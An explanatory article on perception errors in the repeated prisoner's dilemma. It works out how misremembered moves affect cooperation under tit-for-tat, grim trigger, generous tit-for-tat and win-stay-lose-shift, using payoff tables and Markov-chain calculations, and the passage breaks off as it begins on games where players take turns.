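# Perception errors in repeated games: how differing memories of past moves affect cooperation

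## What is a perception error in a repeated game?

In a repeated game, the same players play many times, so each can base their next move on earlier ones. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe, 2025) gives the examples of neighbours who take turns fetching each other's children from school and couples who share the housework. People keep cooperating in these arrangements partly because anyone who stops helping can expect the other to stop as well. This requires each player to know what the other did. A perception error is a mistake about a player's move that leaves the two players disagreeing about what happened. For example, two neighbours might disagree about whether one of them fetched the children on Tuesday, and each may then reason correctly from a different memory of past moves.

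### The game and its payoffs

Game theorists mostly study the problem in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). In the variant that Rossetti and colleagues use, the donation game, a player who cooperates pays a cost c and thereby gives the partner a benefit b, while a player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With the standard payoffs, c = 1 and b = 3, a player earns:

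| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more, whatever the partner does. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* explains that mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of this game if the players meet only once. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.) Both players get 0, when they could have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

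Repeating the game can give a player a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after every round there is a probability δ of another one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry calls the "shadow of the future". Alice follows a harsh rule called grim trigger, cooperating until Bob defects once and then defecting for ever. If Bob always cooperates, he earns 2 in each of an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, counting the present one. If he defects now, he earns 3 and then nothing more. Cooperating is at least as good for him when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experimental study of the same dilemma, gives the general condition as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff from defecting alone, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. A threshold of one third is low, since a game with δ =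 1/3 lasts only a round and a half on average. At δ = 0.8, Bob expects to earn 10 by always cooperating and 3 by defecting now.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium at any δ. Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they knew, they would defect in that round whatever had happened before. Cooperating in the second-to-last round would then gain them nothing later, so they would defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

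The calculation also assumes that Alice punishes Bob if and only if he defected, and that both of them know whether he did. *Playing Against the Machine* states the assumption that both players observe both moves at the end of every round, so the history is common knowledge. A game with perception errors drops this assumption but can otherwise stay the same.

### Strategies, states and private records

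A strategy is a rule that sets a player's next move for every history the player might face. The best known is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It scored highest in both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The second tournament had 63 entrants, all of whom had seen the results of the first.

Players' memory limits the rules they can follow, and *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* starts from this point. A memory-m strategy uses only the last m rounds. Yi, Baek and Choi (2016), in *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat*, call the moves that both players made in those m rounds a "state", and define a strategy as a map from each state to C or D. With a memory of one round there are four states (CC, CD, DC and DD) and 16 strategies.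 With two rounds there are 16 states and 65,536 strategies, and with three rounds there are about 2 × 10^19 strategies, so theorists can check every strategy for short memories but not for longer ones. Tit-for-tat uses only the partner's move from the last round.

For most of their paper, Yi and colleagues assume that each player counts his or her own payoff correctly. They conclude from this that the history is public, so the two players share one state. Once a player can be mistaken, Alice and Bob each have a private record, meaning their own memory of both players' moves. Each picks the next move based on the state in his or her own record, and the two states may differ.

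### Two kinds of mistake

In an implementation error, a player makes a move they didn't intend, such as defecting when they meant to cooperate, and both players see the actual move. A perception error leaves the players with different records of what happened. The usual symbols are e for the implementation error rate and ε for the perception error rate, both per player per round, though authors often swap them. For example, suppose Alice and Bob both mean to cooperate in a round.

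| What happens | Alice's record (Alice, Bob) | Bob's record (Alice, Bob) | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistake | C, C | C, C | 2, 2 |
| Implementation error: Alice slips and defects | D, C | D, C | 3, −1 |
| Perception error: Alice cooperates, Bob reads a defection | C, C | D, C | 2, 2 |

Bob's record is the same in the last two rows, so if he plays tit-for-tat he will defect next time in either case. If Alice defected by mistake, she can recognise his defection as a response to hers and let it pass. But if Bob misread her cooperation as defection, her record shows that he defected first, and if she defects in return, the two can keep punishing each other.

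Players can agree about the moves without agreeing about intentions. After an implementation error, Bob knows that Alice defected, but he may not know that she didn't mean to. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar distinguish "misimplementation" by the actor from "misperception" by the observer, but deliberately count both as noise. In their experiment, noise is a gap between the intended and actual outcome that the actor knows about and the partner does not. Under the definitions above, that is an implementation error, because both players see what the partner received. Findings about "noise" therefore may or may not apply to perception errors, and the reader has to check what each player saw.

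The handbook chapter *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) separates the harm done by a mistake from the harm done by players' disagreement about what happened. In its model, players take turns to move first, and each suspects that the other may be a "bad" type who is always hostile. Occasionally, a player mistakes the other's peaceful act for a hostile one. If both players can see that this has happened, two normal players eventually settle into peace with probability 1, because the player whose act was misread understands the hostile reply and keeps trying. If only the observer sees the signal, and misperceptions are rare enough, a single misperception in the first period keeps first-movers hostile in every later period, even though neither player is bad. Rarer misperceptions make this problem worse because they make an apparent attack more convincing. The game is not a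 prisoner's dilemma, since normal players prefer peace as long as the other side is peaceful, and they care only about the current period. The contrast between seen and unseen misperceptions is therefore more useful here than the permanence of the hostility, which doesn't carry over directly.

### The forms a perception error takes

In the table, Bob misreads Alice's move. *Asymptotic behavior of strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Ioannou, 2014) illustrates this kind of perception error with Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which Soviet forces shot down on 1 September 1983 after it strayed into prohibited airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet officials later claimed that it was on a spy mission. The paper's example of an implementation error is the nuclear-armed American B-52 that crashed near Thule Air Base in Greenland in January 1968. The airliner case involves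 both kinds of error, since the plane strayed off course by mistake before Soviet forces misread the flight.

The observer makes the error, but whether he loses anything in that round depends on how the model defines payoffs. If payoffs follow the true moves, as in the table, both players earn 2 and any harm comes from what Bob does next. *Strategies that enforce linear payoff relationships under observation errors* (Mamiya and Ichinose, 2019) uses a different model, in which each player sees only a private signal, good or bad, and earns a payoff that depends on his own move and that signal. At the standard payoffs, Bob, who cooperated and saw a bad signal, would get −1, while Alice would still get 2. Averaged over the signals, mutual cooperation is then worth 2 − 3ε a round to each player, or 1.7 if one signal in ten is wrong. At ε = 1/3, mutual defection is worth as much as mutual cooperation,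 and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

A player can also make a perception error by miscounting her own payoff. Yi and colleagues consider this case near the end of their paper, when they relax their opening assumption. Bob cooperates and Alice earns 2, but she believes she earned −1 and concludes that he defected.

A player can also defect while believing that she has cooperated. For example, Alice may think she has sent Bob the money she owed him when the transfer actually failed. Bob's record of the round is then correct and hers is false. In this case the error immediately harms Bob, who earns −1, while Alice earns 3 without knowing it. It resembles an implementation error, except that Alice is unaware of her mistake and so will take Bob's retaliation for an unprovoked attack. A third party who saw the round could correct her.

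Ioannou adds a form of perception error in which a player carries out the intended move but misperceives it. For example, Alice cooperates but records that she defected. The error doesn't change anyone's payoff in that round, and for many strategies it has no later effect either. Players who always cooperate or always defect ignore the record, and a player who uses tit-for-tat never consults her own last move. The error does matter under win-stay-lose-shift, the rule of cooperating if both players made the same move last round and defecting otherwise. If the moves matched and a player following this rule misperceives one of them, she sees a mismatch and defects. If she misperceives both, the errors cancel and she makes the right move.

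Finally, both players may see the round correctly and one of them may forget it later. The error causes no loss in the original round, but afterwards the player who forgot has an incorrect record. *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks* models this as a fixed probability of recalling the partner's cooperation as defection, or the reverse, and notes that most studies of errors in repeated games have assumed perfect memory. That assumption looks too strong. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare*, a study of how people remember their partners, cites an experiment by Stevens and colleagues in which people made many errors in tracking just the last action of each partner, which is all that tit-for-tat requires. Forgetting can also leave a blank instead of a false entry, so that the player has no false memory of defection to act on. In *Social Closure and the Evolution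 of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, players who use tit-for-tat recall the partner's last action only with some probability, and otherwise use a default behaviour.

### Why the payoffs must not give the answer away

A perception error can last only if a player's earnings don't reveal the true move, and every model needs some way to ensure this. The four standard payoffs are all different, so Bob should otherwise be able to work out Alice's move from his own earnings. If he cooperated, earning 2 means that she cooperated, and earning −1 means that she defected. A player who believes she cooperated, but earns 3 instead of the 2 she expected, should also realise that something is wrong.

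Mamiya and Ichinose tie the payoff to the signal, so that it contains no further information. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, payoffs follow the true actions, but the players do not learn what those payoffs were. Another method is to add noise to the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Jonathan Bendor in which a player who cooperates against a defector earns the usual amount plus a random shock that averages zero, and has to infer the partner's move from the total. At the standard payoffs, a shock of +3 would make being exploited look exactly like mutual cooperation. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested a version of this idea in the laboratory and found that the noise reduced cooperation. Hidden payoffs are also plausible outside the laboratory, where favours differ in kind, their benefits often arrive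 late, and nobody announces the payoffs after each round.

### Errors in one direction or both

Some models allow mistakes in only one direction. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a player may mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one but never the reverse, an assumption made mainly to keep the algebra simple. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* is about reputation rather than repeated meetings. It also considers the opposite case, in which observers mistake defection for cooperation, because defectors have a reason to disguise what they do. In Mamiya and Ichinose's model, the signal can be wrong in either direction.

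The direction of a perception error matters. An unfavourable error, in which a player mistakes cooperation for defection, can start a conflict between players who were cooperating, while a favourable error, in which a player mistakes defection for cooperation, can end one but can also let a real defector go unpunished. *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Signorino, 1996) found that favourable errors helped players using forgiving strategies escape perpetual defection or out-of-step retaliation, but also exposed them to exploitation. Van Lange and colleagues studied only unfavourable errors, partly because people look harder for a motive when an outcome hurts them, and partly because they expected these errors to be more common in real life, though this expectation is not a measurement of how often each kind occurs.

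While both players are cooperating, the only possible perception error is to mistake cooperation for defection. If each player independently misreads the other's move with probability ε per round, at least one of them does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)², which is close to 2ε when ε is small. A misperception therefore occurs about every 50 rounds at ε = 1% and about every five at ε = 10%. Whether play usually returns to mutual cooperation before the next misperception depends on how this interval compares with the recovery time, the average number of rounds from a misperception until both players cooperate steadily again.

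## What does one misperceived move do to the state of the game?

Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat and have been cooperating. In round 1 of the table below, Bob cooperates, but Alice takes his move for a defection. Neither player makes another mistake.

| Round | Actual moves (Alice, Bob) | Alice's record | Bob's record | Payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, D (false) | C, C | 2, 2 |
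| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C | 3, −1 |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | C, D | −1, 3 |
| 4 | D, C | D, C | D, C | 3, −1 |
| 5 | C, D | C, D | C, D | −1, 3 |

In round 2, Alice copies the defection she thinks she saw, while Bob copies her cooperation. In round 3, Bob copies Alice's real defection, and she copies his cooperation. They keep swapping roles every round until the game ends, with both following tit-for-tat correctly. Each player earns 3 − 1 = 2 over any two of these rounds, or 1 per round, which is half of what each earned under mutual cooperation.

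After round 5, the two records differ in only one entry, but because of it each player believes the other defected first. Boyd and Mathew (2021) say this kind of disagreement makes perception errors harder to deal with than slips the player notices. Alice has no reason to put up with Bob's retaliation, because as far as she knows she did nothing wrong.

In Boyd and Mathew's own model, Alice defects but mistakenly believes that she cooperated, while Bob sees the defection. Between two tit-for-tat players, this kind of error makes little difference, except that the damage starts one round earlier, with Alice's unknowing defection. Bob defects in round 2, Alice defects in response in round 3, and they alternate from there.

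### Why the disagreement ends after m rounds

Tit-for-tat depends only on the previous round, so the false entry affects a single decision, Alice's move in round 2. With any limited-memory strategy, a false entry similarly drops out of memory after a limited number of rounds.

Suppose both players use memory-m strategies, Alice makes a false entry in round t, and nobody makes another error. The players look back on round t when they choose their moves for rounds t + 1 to t + m. When they choose for round t + m + 1, they look back only on rounds t + 1 to t + m. Both of them recorded every move in those rounds correctly, including any defection that Alice made because of her false entry. Their records of the last m rounds are therefore identical, and they stay identical unless there is a new error. Yi and colleagues use this fact when they ask how their memory-2 strategy would cope with a misperception.

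While Alice and Bob remember the past moves differently, predicting what happens next requires both of their states, because each player acts on their own. With two rounds of memory, each player has 16 possible states, so there are up to 256 combinations. Once the false entry drops out of memory, a single state describes the game again.

The proof assumes that no new errors occur during those m rounds, because another misperception would start the m rounds over. If each player misreads a move with probability ε per round, the chance of getting through m rounds without an error is (1 − ε)^(2m). For m = 3, that is 94% at ε = 1% and 53% at ε = 10%. If one player remembers more rounds than the other, m is the length of the longer memory.

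It also matters that the strategy uses only the last m rounds. Economists call this property bounded recall. *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring* (Mailath and Olszewski, 2008) defines it as requiring the same play after any two histories that agree over a fixed number of the most recent periods. A strategy can be simple without having bounded recall. One can describe a strategy as a machine that switches between a few internal states, such as "trusting" and "punishing", as moves come in, and even a very simple machine can let an early move affect play indefinitely. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (Murase and Baek, 2020) gives the example of contrite tit-for-tat, a variant of tit-for-tat in which a player accepts punishment for a defection they know was wrong. It needs only four internal states, which record whether each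 player is currently in good or bad standing, but no fixed number of past rounds is always enough to work out which state it is in.

Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, consider two copies of a machine with K states. The copies start in different states that can both be reached by the same round, and then receive the same observations. Mailath and Morris prove that either the copies always end up in the same state within K(K − 1) rounds, or some sequence of observations keeps them apart forever. There are only K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different states, so if the copies are still apart after that many rounds, some pair must have occurred twice. Repeating the observations between those two occurrences then keeps the copies apart forever. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are both two-state machines, so K(K − 1) is two. Two copies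 of tit-for-tat always reach the same state within one round, while two copies of grim trigger can stay apart forever.

### Why the harm can outlast the disagreement

The aftermath of a misperception thus has two phases. In the first, which lasts at most m rounds, the players act on different records of past moves. In the second, they agree about everything their strategies depend on, but have to return to cooperation from whatever state the first phase left them in. For the tit-for-tat players, the first phase ends after round 2, and all the retaliation from round 3 onwards belongs to the second.

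Agreement doesn't help them because the history they now agree on contains a real defection. In round 3, both players remember that Alice defected and Bob cooperated in round 2. They would remember the same if Alice had read Bob's earlier move correctly but slipped and defected in round 2. El Seidy, Arafat and Taha (2013) make this equivalence precise in *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games*. With errors at rate ε, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 1 − ε after the partner cooperates and ε after the partner defects, whether the errors are misreadings or slips. The equivalence doesn't hold for every strategy. An unconditional defector who misreads a move still defects, whereas a slip would make her cooperate.

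A player who remembers only one round can't make use of the difference between a misreading and a slip. As Yi and colleagues point out, she can't tell from the last round alone whether her own move was right, because that depends on what she was responding to. With two rounds of memory she can check, and the result differs between the two cases. After a slip, Alice can see that she defected against a cooperator and should make a concession to Bob, whereas after a misreading, by her record, she was right to defect.

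What happens in the second phase depends on the strategies, and there are four possible outcomes.

| What ends the retaliation | Example | Rounds lost |
|---|---|---|
| The strategies themselves | Win-stay-lose-shift | 2 |
| An act of forgiveness, by chance | Generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates with probability q after a defection | Depends on q |
| Another error | Tit-for-tat | 3/(2ε) on average |
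| Nothing | Grim trigger | All the rest |

Some strategies avoid the second phase by not reacting. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, so a single false entry never produces a real defection. But other players can exploit this tolerance. Yi and colleagues show that tit-for-two-tats can get stuck in a four-round loop against win-stay-lose-shift, in which it cooperates twice while its partner defects, both defect once, and then it defects once while its partner cooperates. At the standard payoffs, it earns 1 per loop and its partner earns 5.

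The figure for tit-for-tat takes a little working out. During the alternation, one player has always just defected and the other has just cooperated. If the player who suffered the defection misreads it as cooperation, both cooperate in the next round. If the other player misreads the cooperation as defection, both defect. Each of these has probability ε per round, so after about 1/(2ε) rounds play moves to mutual cooperation or mutual defection, with equal chances. Mutual defection lasts another 1/(2ε) rounds on average, until one player misreads a defection as cooperation, and even that usually only brings back the alternation. If W is the average wait for mutual cooperation, starting from the alternation, then

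W = 1/(2ε) + ½ × (1/(2ε) + W),

which gives W = 3/(2ε), or 150 rounds at ε = 1%.

At that error rate, mutual cooperation lasts about 50 rounds before someone misreads a move. Two tit-for-tat players therefore both cooperate in about 50 rounds out of every 200, or a quarter of the time. This share does not depend on the error rate. If misperceptions are ten times rarer, cooperation lasts ten times longer, but the wait for the error that restores it is also ten times longer. Murase and Baek write that slips reduce the long-run payoff to what two players would get by choosing their moves at random. At the standard payoffs that is 1 per round, and by El Seidy and colleagues' equivalence the same result holds for misreadings.

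This assumes that errors happen in both directions. If players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection but never the reverse, the alternation can only turn into mutual defection, and misperception alone can't end it. Tit-for-tat then belongs in the last row of the table. Players can still escape mutual defection if they also make slips, and Yi and colleagues rely on this for their own strategy, TFT-anti-TFT. If e is the rate of slips, they estimate that two players using the strategy return to cooperation after on the order of 1/e rounds, and conclude that it can withstand misperceptions if these happen much less often than slips.

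### Grim trigger

Under grim trigger, one misperception is enough to end cooperation permanently. If Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation in round 1 for defection, she defects in round 2. Bob sees this, and both defect from round 3 onwards. Because the strategy depends on the whole history of the game, the false entry never drops out of Alice's record. It hardly matters from round 4 onwards, though, because each player then has a real defection by the other to punish.

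This outcome doesn't require unlimited memory. A memory-1 version of grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. Alice's false entry drops out after one round, as the proof requires, and the players' records agree from round 2 onwards. But the false entry has already made her defect in round 2, so both players defect in round 3 and in every round after that. Even a favourable misreading can't restart cooperation, because each player correctly remembers that their own last move was a defection.

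The chance that cooperation under grim trigger survives n rounds is (1 − ε)^(2n). At ε = 1%, it falls to about half after 35 rounds and 13% after 100.

The usual calculation of whether grim trigger is an equilibrium barely reflects this fragility. Mailath and Morris analyse a version with the same payoffs as here, in which both players see one shared signal after each round and start punishing if it is bad. The signal is good with probability p if both cooperated and with probability q if only one did. Grim trigger is then an equilibrium if the probability of another round, δ, is greater than 1/(3p − 2q). With a perfect signal (p = 1 and q = 0), this threshold is one third. With p = 0.98 and q = 0.02, it rises only to 0.345, although false alarms end cooperation after 50 rounds on average. With private records, players may not start punishing together as they do when they share a signal,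 which makes it harder for each to know what the other will do next.

### How rare must misperceptions be?

For strategies that do return to cooperation, let L be the average number of rounds for which cooperation lasts until somebody misreads a move, and let D be the recovery time, counted in rounds lost. The game then goes through cycles of L + D rounds on average, of which L are cooperative, so the players spend a share

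L/(L + D)

of their time cooperating. L is about 1/(2ε), or 50 rounds at ε = 1%, which gives:

| Recovery time D | Share of time cooperating |
|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 96% |
| 50 rounds | 50% |
| 1,000 rounds | 5% |

Tit-for-tat, with D = 150, comes out at 25%, as it should.

Substituting for L gives a share of 1/(1 + 2εD), which depends only on the product of the error rate and the recovery time, so halving either has the same effect. To cooperate at least 90% of the time, players need D to be no more than 1/(18ε), which is about five and a half rounds at ε = 1% and about half a round at ε = 10%. Players who answer every apparent defection with a defection cannot meet the half-round limit, because even a single reply takes a round. With D = 1 and ε = 10%, the share is 83%.

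The players' payoff depends on how much of the time they both cooperate and on how they spend the recovery. If they both cooperate half the time and, like the tit-for-tat players, take turns defecting for the other half, they average 1.5 per round. If they both defect for the other half, they average 1.

The formula becomes unreliable when new errors often occur during recovery, if D was calculated by following a single misperception and assuming no others. D was calculated this way for win-stay-lose-shift above. At ε = 1%, the chance of another misreading during a two-round recovery is only about 4%, and the formula is almost exact. At ε = 10%, it predicts that two players using win-stay-lose-shift will cooperate 71% of the time, whereas following all the possible moves from round to round gives 67%. With a 50-round recovery, new errors are a problem at much lower error rates. Even at ε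 = 1%, the chance of another misreading during the recovery is 63%, and that error might prolong the recovery or cut it short, depending on the strategy. If D is calculated with later errors included, as in the 3/(2ε) for tit-for-tat, the formula works at any error rate, provided that L is also exact.

The formula also describes a long-run average, which may not mean much in a short game. At δ = 0.8 a game lasts five rounds on average. With 1% errors, about nine in ten games between cooperating players will end without any misperception, so grim trigger would do well enough.

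Boyd and Mathew say that nobody has measured how large ε really is. They expect misperceptions to be common, because people often have to judge whether a partner has cooperated without knowing how much the partner gave up to help, and tend to read ambiguous situations in their own interest. They cite simulations that assume error rates of 10%, and in one case up to 50%, and laboratory experiments with rates of 12.5% to 15%. If these were rates of misperception per player per round, cooperation would last five rounds at 10% and between three and four at the laboratory rates. Even a two-round recovery would then take up a large part of the game. Boyd and Mathew accept that win-stay-lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat can restore cooperation when errors are rare, but say that nobody has shown either of them sustaining it when misperceptions are frequent.

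## Which simple strategies return to cooperation, and how fast?

Game theorists can answer this question exactly for players who remember only a round or two, because such players can be in only a few states. They list the states, work out the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and calculate how often the players cooperate in the long run. In the examples below, both players use the same strategy. Each remembers her own moves correctly but misreads her partner's move with probability ε per round, mistaking cooperation for defection or the reverse. The rates are calculated from these assumptions, not measurements of how people behave.

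### Tit-for-tat as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a process in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state. If two players each remember only the last round, their game is a Markov chain with four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, with Alice's move written first. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) assigns each state the probability that Alice cooperates next and the probability that Bob does. The players choose independently, so the chance of each next state is the product of the probabilities of the two moves in it.

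Errors are included in the probabilities of cooperating. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a player who cooperates 95% of the time after the partner cooperates may be randomising on purpose, or may always mean to cooperate and fail one time in 20. The chain is the same in both cases. A tit-for-tat player who misreads moves at rate ε cooperates with probability 1 − ε after the partner cooperates and ε after the partner defects. This gives the following chances of moving from one state to the next.

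| Last round | CC next | CD next | DC next | DD next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | ε² |
| CD | ε(1 − ε) | ε² | (1 − ε)² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DC | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² | ε² | ε(1 − ε) |
| DD | ε² | ε(1 − ε) | ε(1 − ε) | (1 − ε)² |

Each row adds up to 1 because some state must come next. With tit-for-tat, each column also adds up to 1, which isn't true of most strategies. If the players are equally likely to be in any of the four states, their chance of being in CC next round is a quarter of the CC column's total, which is again a quarter. The same is true of the other three states, so the shares stay equal. No other long-run shares are possible because, as Yi and colleagues explain, errors eventually move the players out of any loop and make their first moves irrelevant.

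Two tit-for-tat players thus spend exactly a quarter of their time in each state, and each cooperates half the time. This matches the earlier estimate for mutual cooperation and holds for any ε strictly between 0 and 1.

In the donation game, the players' cooperation rates also determine their payoffs. Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, calculate a player's average payoff as b times the partner's cooperation rate minus c times the player's own. When both cooperate at the same rate x, each earns x(b − c), or 2x at the standard payoffs.

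The long-run rate therefore jumps from 1 to one half as soon as errors become possible. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even at arbitrarily low levels of noise. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) finds a similar jump when strategies compete in a population, although it studies slips rather than perception errors. Among deterministic rules that react only to the partner's last move, repetition strongly favours cooperation when nobody makes errors, but gives it no advantage at any error rate above zero. When the rules also depend on a player's own last move, repetition still helps cooperation while errors are rare.

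### How long tit-for-tat takes to collapse

The long run may be a long way off. Alice's move in round 10 copies Bob's move in round 9, which copied hers in round 8, and so on back to the start. A game between two tit-for-tat players is really two separate chains of copying, one beginning with Alice's first move and the other with Bob's. Each misreading flips the move that passes along its chain, and nothing in the strategy ever flips it back. After n copies, a move is still cooperative if the number of flips so far is even, which has probability

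½[1 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ].

At ε = 1%, two tit-for-tat players still cooperate 75% of the time in round 35. If the probability of another round is δ = 0.8, a game lasts five rounds on average, and they cooperate in about 96% of their moves. At δ = 0.99, a game lasts 100 rounds on average, and they cooperate in about 67%. The drop to one half at tiny error rates therefore applies to endless games. In a game of ordinary length, an error rate of one in a million would hardly matter.

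### Generous tit-for-tat

Molander proposed some unconditional generosity as the remedy, and showed that a player can be this generous without risking exploitation. In generous tit-for-tat, a player who perceives the partner's move as a defection still cooperates with probability q.

If Bob cooperated, Alice cooperates if she reads his move correctly (probability 1 − ε) or misreads it as a defection but forgives it (probability εq), for a total probability of 1 − ε(1 − q). If Bob defected, she cooperates if she misreads his move as cooperation (probability ε) or reads it correctly but forgives it (probability (1 − ε)q), for a total probability of q + ε(1 − q).

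Let x be the long-run cooperation rate. A share x of Bob's moves are cooperative and 1 − x are defections, and Alice, who uses the same strategy, must also cooperate at rate x. So

x = x[1 − ε(1 − q)] + (1 − x)[q + ε(1 − q)],

and solving for x gives

x = [q + ε(1 − q)] / [q + 2ε(1 − q)].

With q = 0 this is one half, as it should be for plain tit-for-tat. For other values of q, the formula gives these cooperation rates:

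| q | ε = 1% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.924 | 0.679 |
| 0.25 | 0.972 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.917 |

When errors are rare, a little generosity can keep cooperation high. Generous players who fall into retaliation can get out without another misreading, because one of them forgives after about 1/q rounds, however small ε is. The cooperation rate depends on how q compares with ε. If both are small and equal, it is only about two thirds.

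Recovery time varies. Suppose that errors are rare, q = 0.5, and Alice misreads one of Bob's moves as a defection. Half the time she cooperates anyway, and no cooperation is lost. Otherwise she defects, and Bob has an even chance of forgiving her. If he retaliates, she has an even chance of forgiving him, and so on. The players therefore lose one round of mutual cooperation after a quarter of misreadings, two rounds after an eighth, and three or more after the remaining eighth. The average loss is (1 − q)/q rounds, which is one round at q = 0.5 and nine at q = 0.1.

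This average can serve as the recovery time D in the survival rule, under which players both cooperate for a share 1/(1 + 2εD) of the time. For q = 0.5, the rule gives 98% at ε = 1% and 83% at ε = 10%. The exact shares are 98% and 84%. (They equal x², because each player's move belongs to a different chain of copying, so the two moves in any round are independent.)

By this measure, more generosity is always better, and q = 1 gives full cooperation, but anyone can exploit a player who cooperates unconditionally. In Boyd and Mathew's model, the largest q that keeps defectors from invading falls from about 0.6 when errors are rare to below 0.4 when they are common. At q = 0.4 and ε = 10%, the formula above gives a cooperation rate of 0.885. Generosity also makes a player's moves partly random, and Yi and colleagues note that random rules are unpopular in public policy.

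### Win-stay-lose-shift

Win-stay-lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move last round, restores cooperation without any randomness. Nowak and Sigmund (1993, *Nature*) call the strategy Pavlov and list two advantages over tit-for-tat: it can correct occasional mistakes, and it exploits partners who always cooperate. The table shows what happens if Alice mistakes Bob's cooperation in round 1 for a defection.

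| Round | Actual moves (Alice, Bob) | What Alice remembers | What Bob remembers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, D (false) | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 3 | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| 4 | C, C | C, C | C, C |

Under win-stay-lose-shift, Alice defects in round 2 because she remembers that her move and Bob's differed in round 1, while Bob cooperates because he remembers that they matched. Both correctly remember that their moves differed in round 2, so both defect in round 3. Their moves now match, so both cooperate again in round 4. A tit-for-tat player in Alice's position would have cooperated in round 3, and the alternation would have begun.

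The only thing each player needs to know is whether the two moves matched. If a player remembers her own move correctly, she gets this wrong exactly when she misreads the partner's, so with probability ε. After a match, each player therefore cooperates with probability 1 − ε, and after a mismatch with probability ε. In both cases, the players make different moves in the next round if exactly one of them has made an error. The probability of this is

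M = 2ε(1 − ε).

Since M is the same after a match as after a mismatch, it is also the long-run share of rounds in which the players' moves differ. The other 1 − M of rounds are matches. Both players cooperate in the next round with probability (1 − ε)² after a match and ε² after a mismatch, so mutual cooperation takes up a share

(1 − M)(1 − ε)² + Mε²

of all rounds. In the mismatched rounds exactly one of the two cooperates, which adds M/2 to each player's cooperation rate:

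x = (1 − M)(1 − ε)² + Mε² + M/2.

The formula simplifies to (1 − M)(1 − ε) + Mε, which gives 0.971 at ε = 1% and 0.756 at ε = 10%.

The derivation also shows that two rounds after any event, players using the strategy are exactly as likely to be cooperating as they would have been without it. The chance that their moves match in one round doesn't depend on what they did in the round before, and the following round depends only on whether those moves matched. No version of generous tit-for-tat with q below 1 can guarantee such a recovery, because a run of retaliation always has some chance of continuing.

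Even so, win-stay-lose-shift loses more than generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.5. Every misreading during mutual cooperation leads to a defection, because a win-stay-lose-shift player who cooperates and sees a defection always defects next. Both players must then defect in the same round before cooperation can return. Alice defects in rounds 2 and 3 and Bob in round 3, for a total of three defections per misreading. Generous tit-for-tat players with q = 0.5 average only one, because they often cooperate despite the defection they think they saw, and when they do retaliate, they take turns defecting. At the standard payoffs, each defection reduces the players' combined earnings by b − c = 2, so a misreading reduces them by 6 for a win-stay-lose-shift pair and by 2 on average for a generous pair.

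When errors are rare, generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a defection with probability q, averages (1 − q)/q defections per misreading. Win-stay-lose-shift averages three, so generous tit-for-tat does better only if q is above one quarter. At an error rate of ε = 10%, the break-even value of q falls to about 0.17, because new misreadings often interrupt the two-round recovery that win-stay-lose-shift depends on.

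Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, also finds that win-stay-lose-shift leads to cooperation when each player sees only a private signal of the other's move, provided strategies are limited to machines with two internal states.

### When players take turns

Win-stay-lose-shift works so well because the players move simultaneously, but many favours aren't exchanged that way. Park and colleagues study games in which players move alternately, as people do when they ask each other for help at different times, or vampire bats when they share blood. Each player responds to her own last move and her partner's, but the two players never respond to the same pair of moves.

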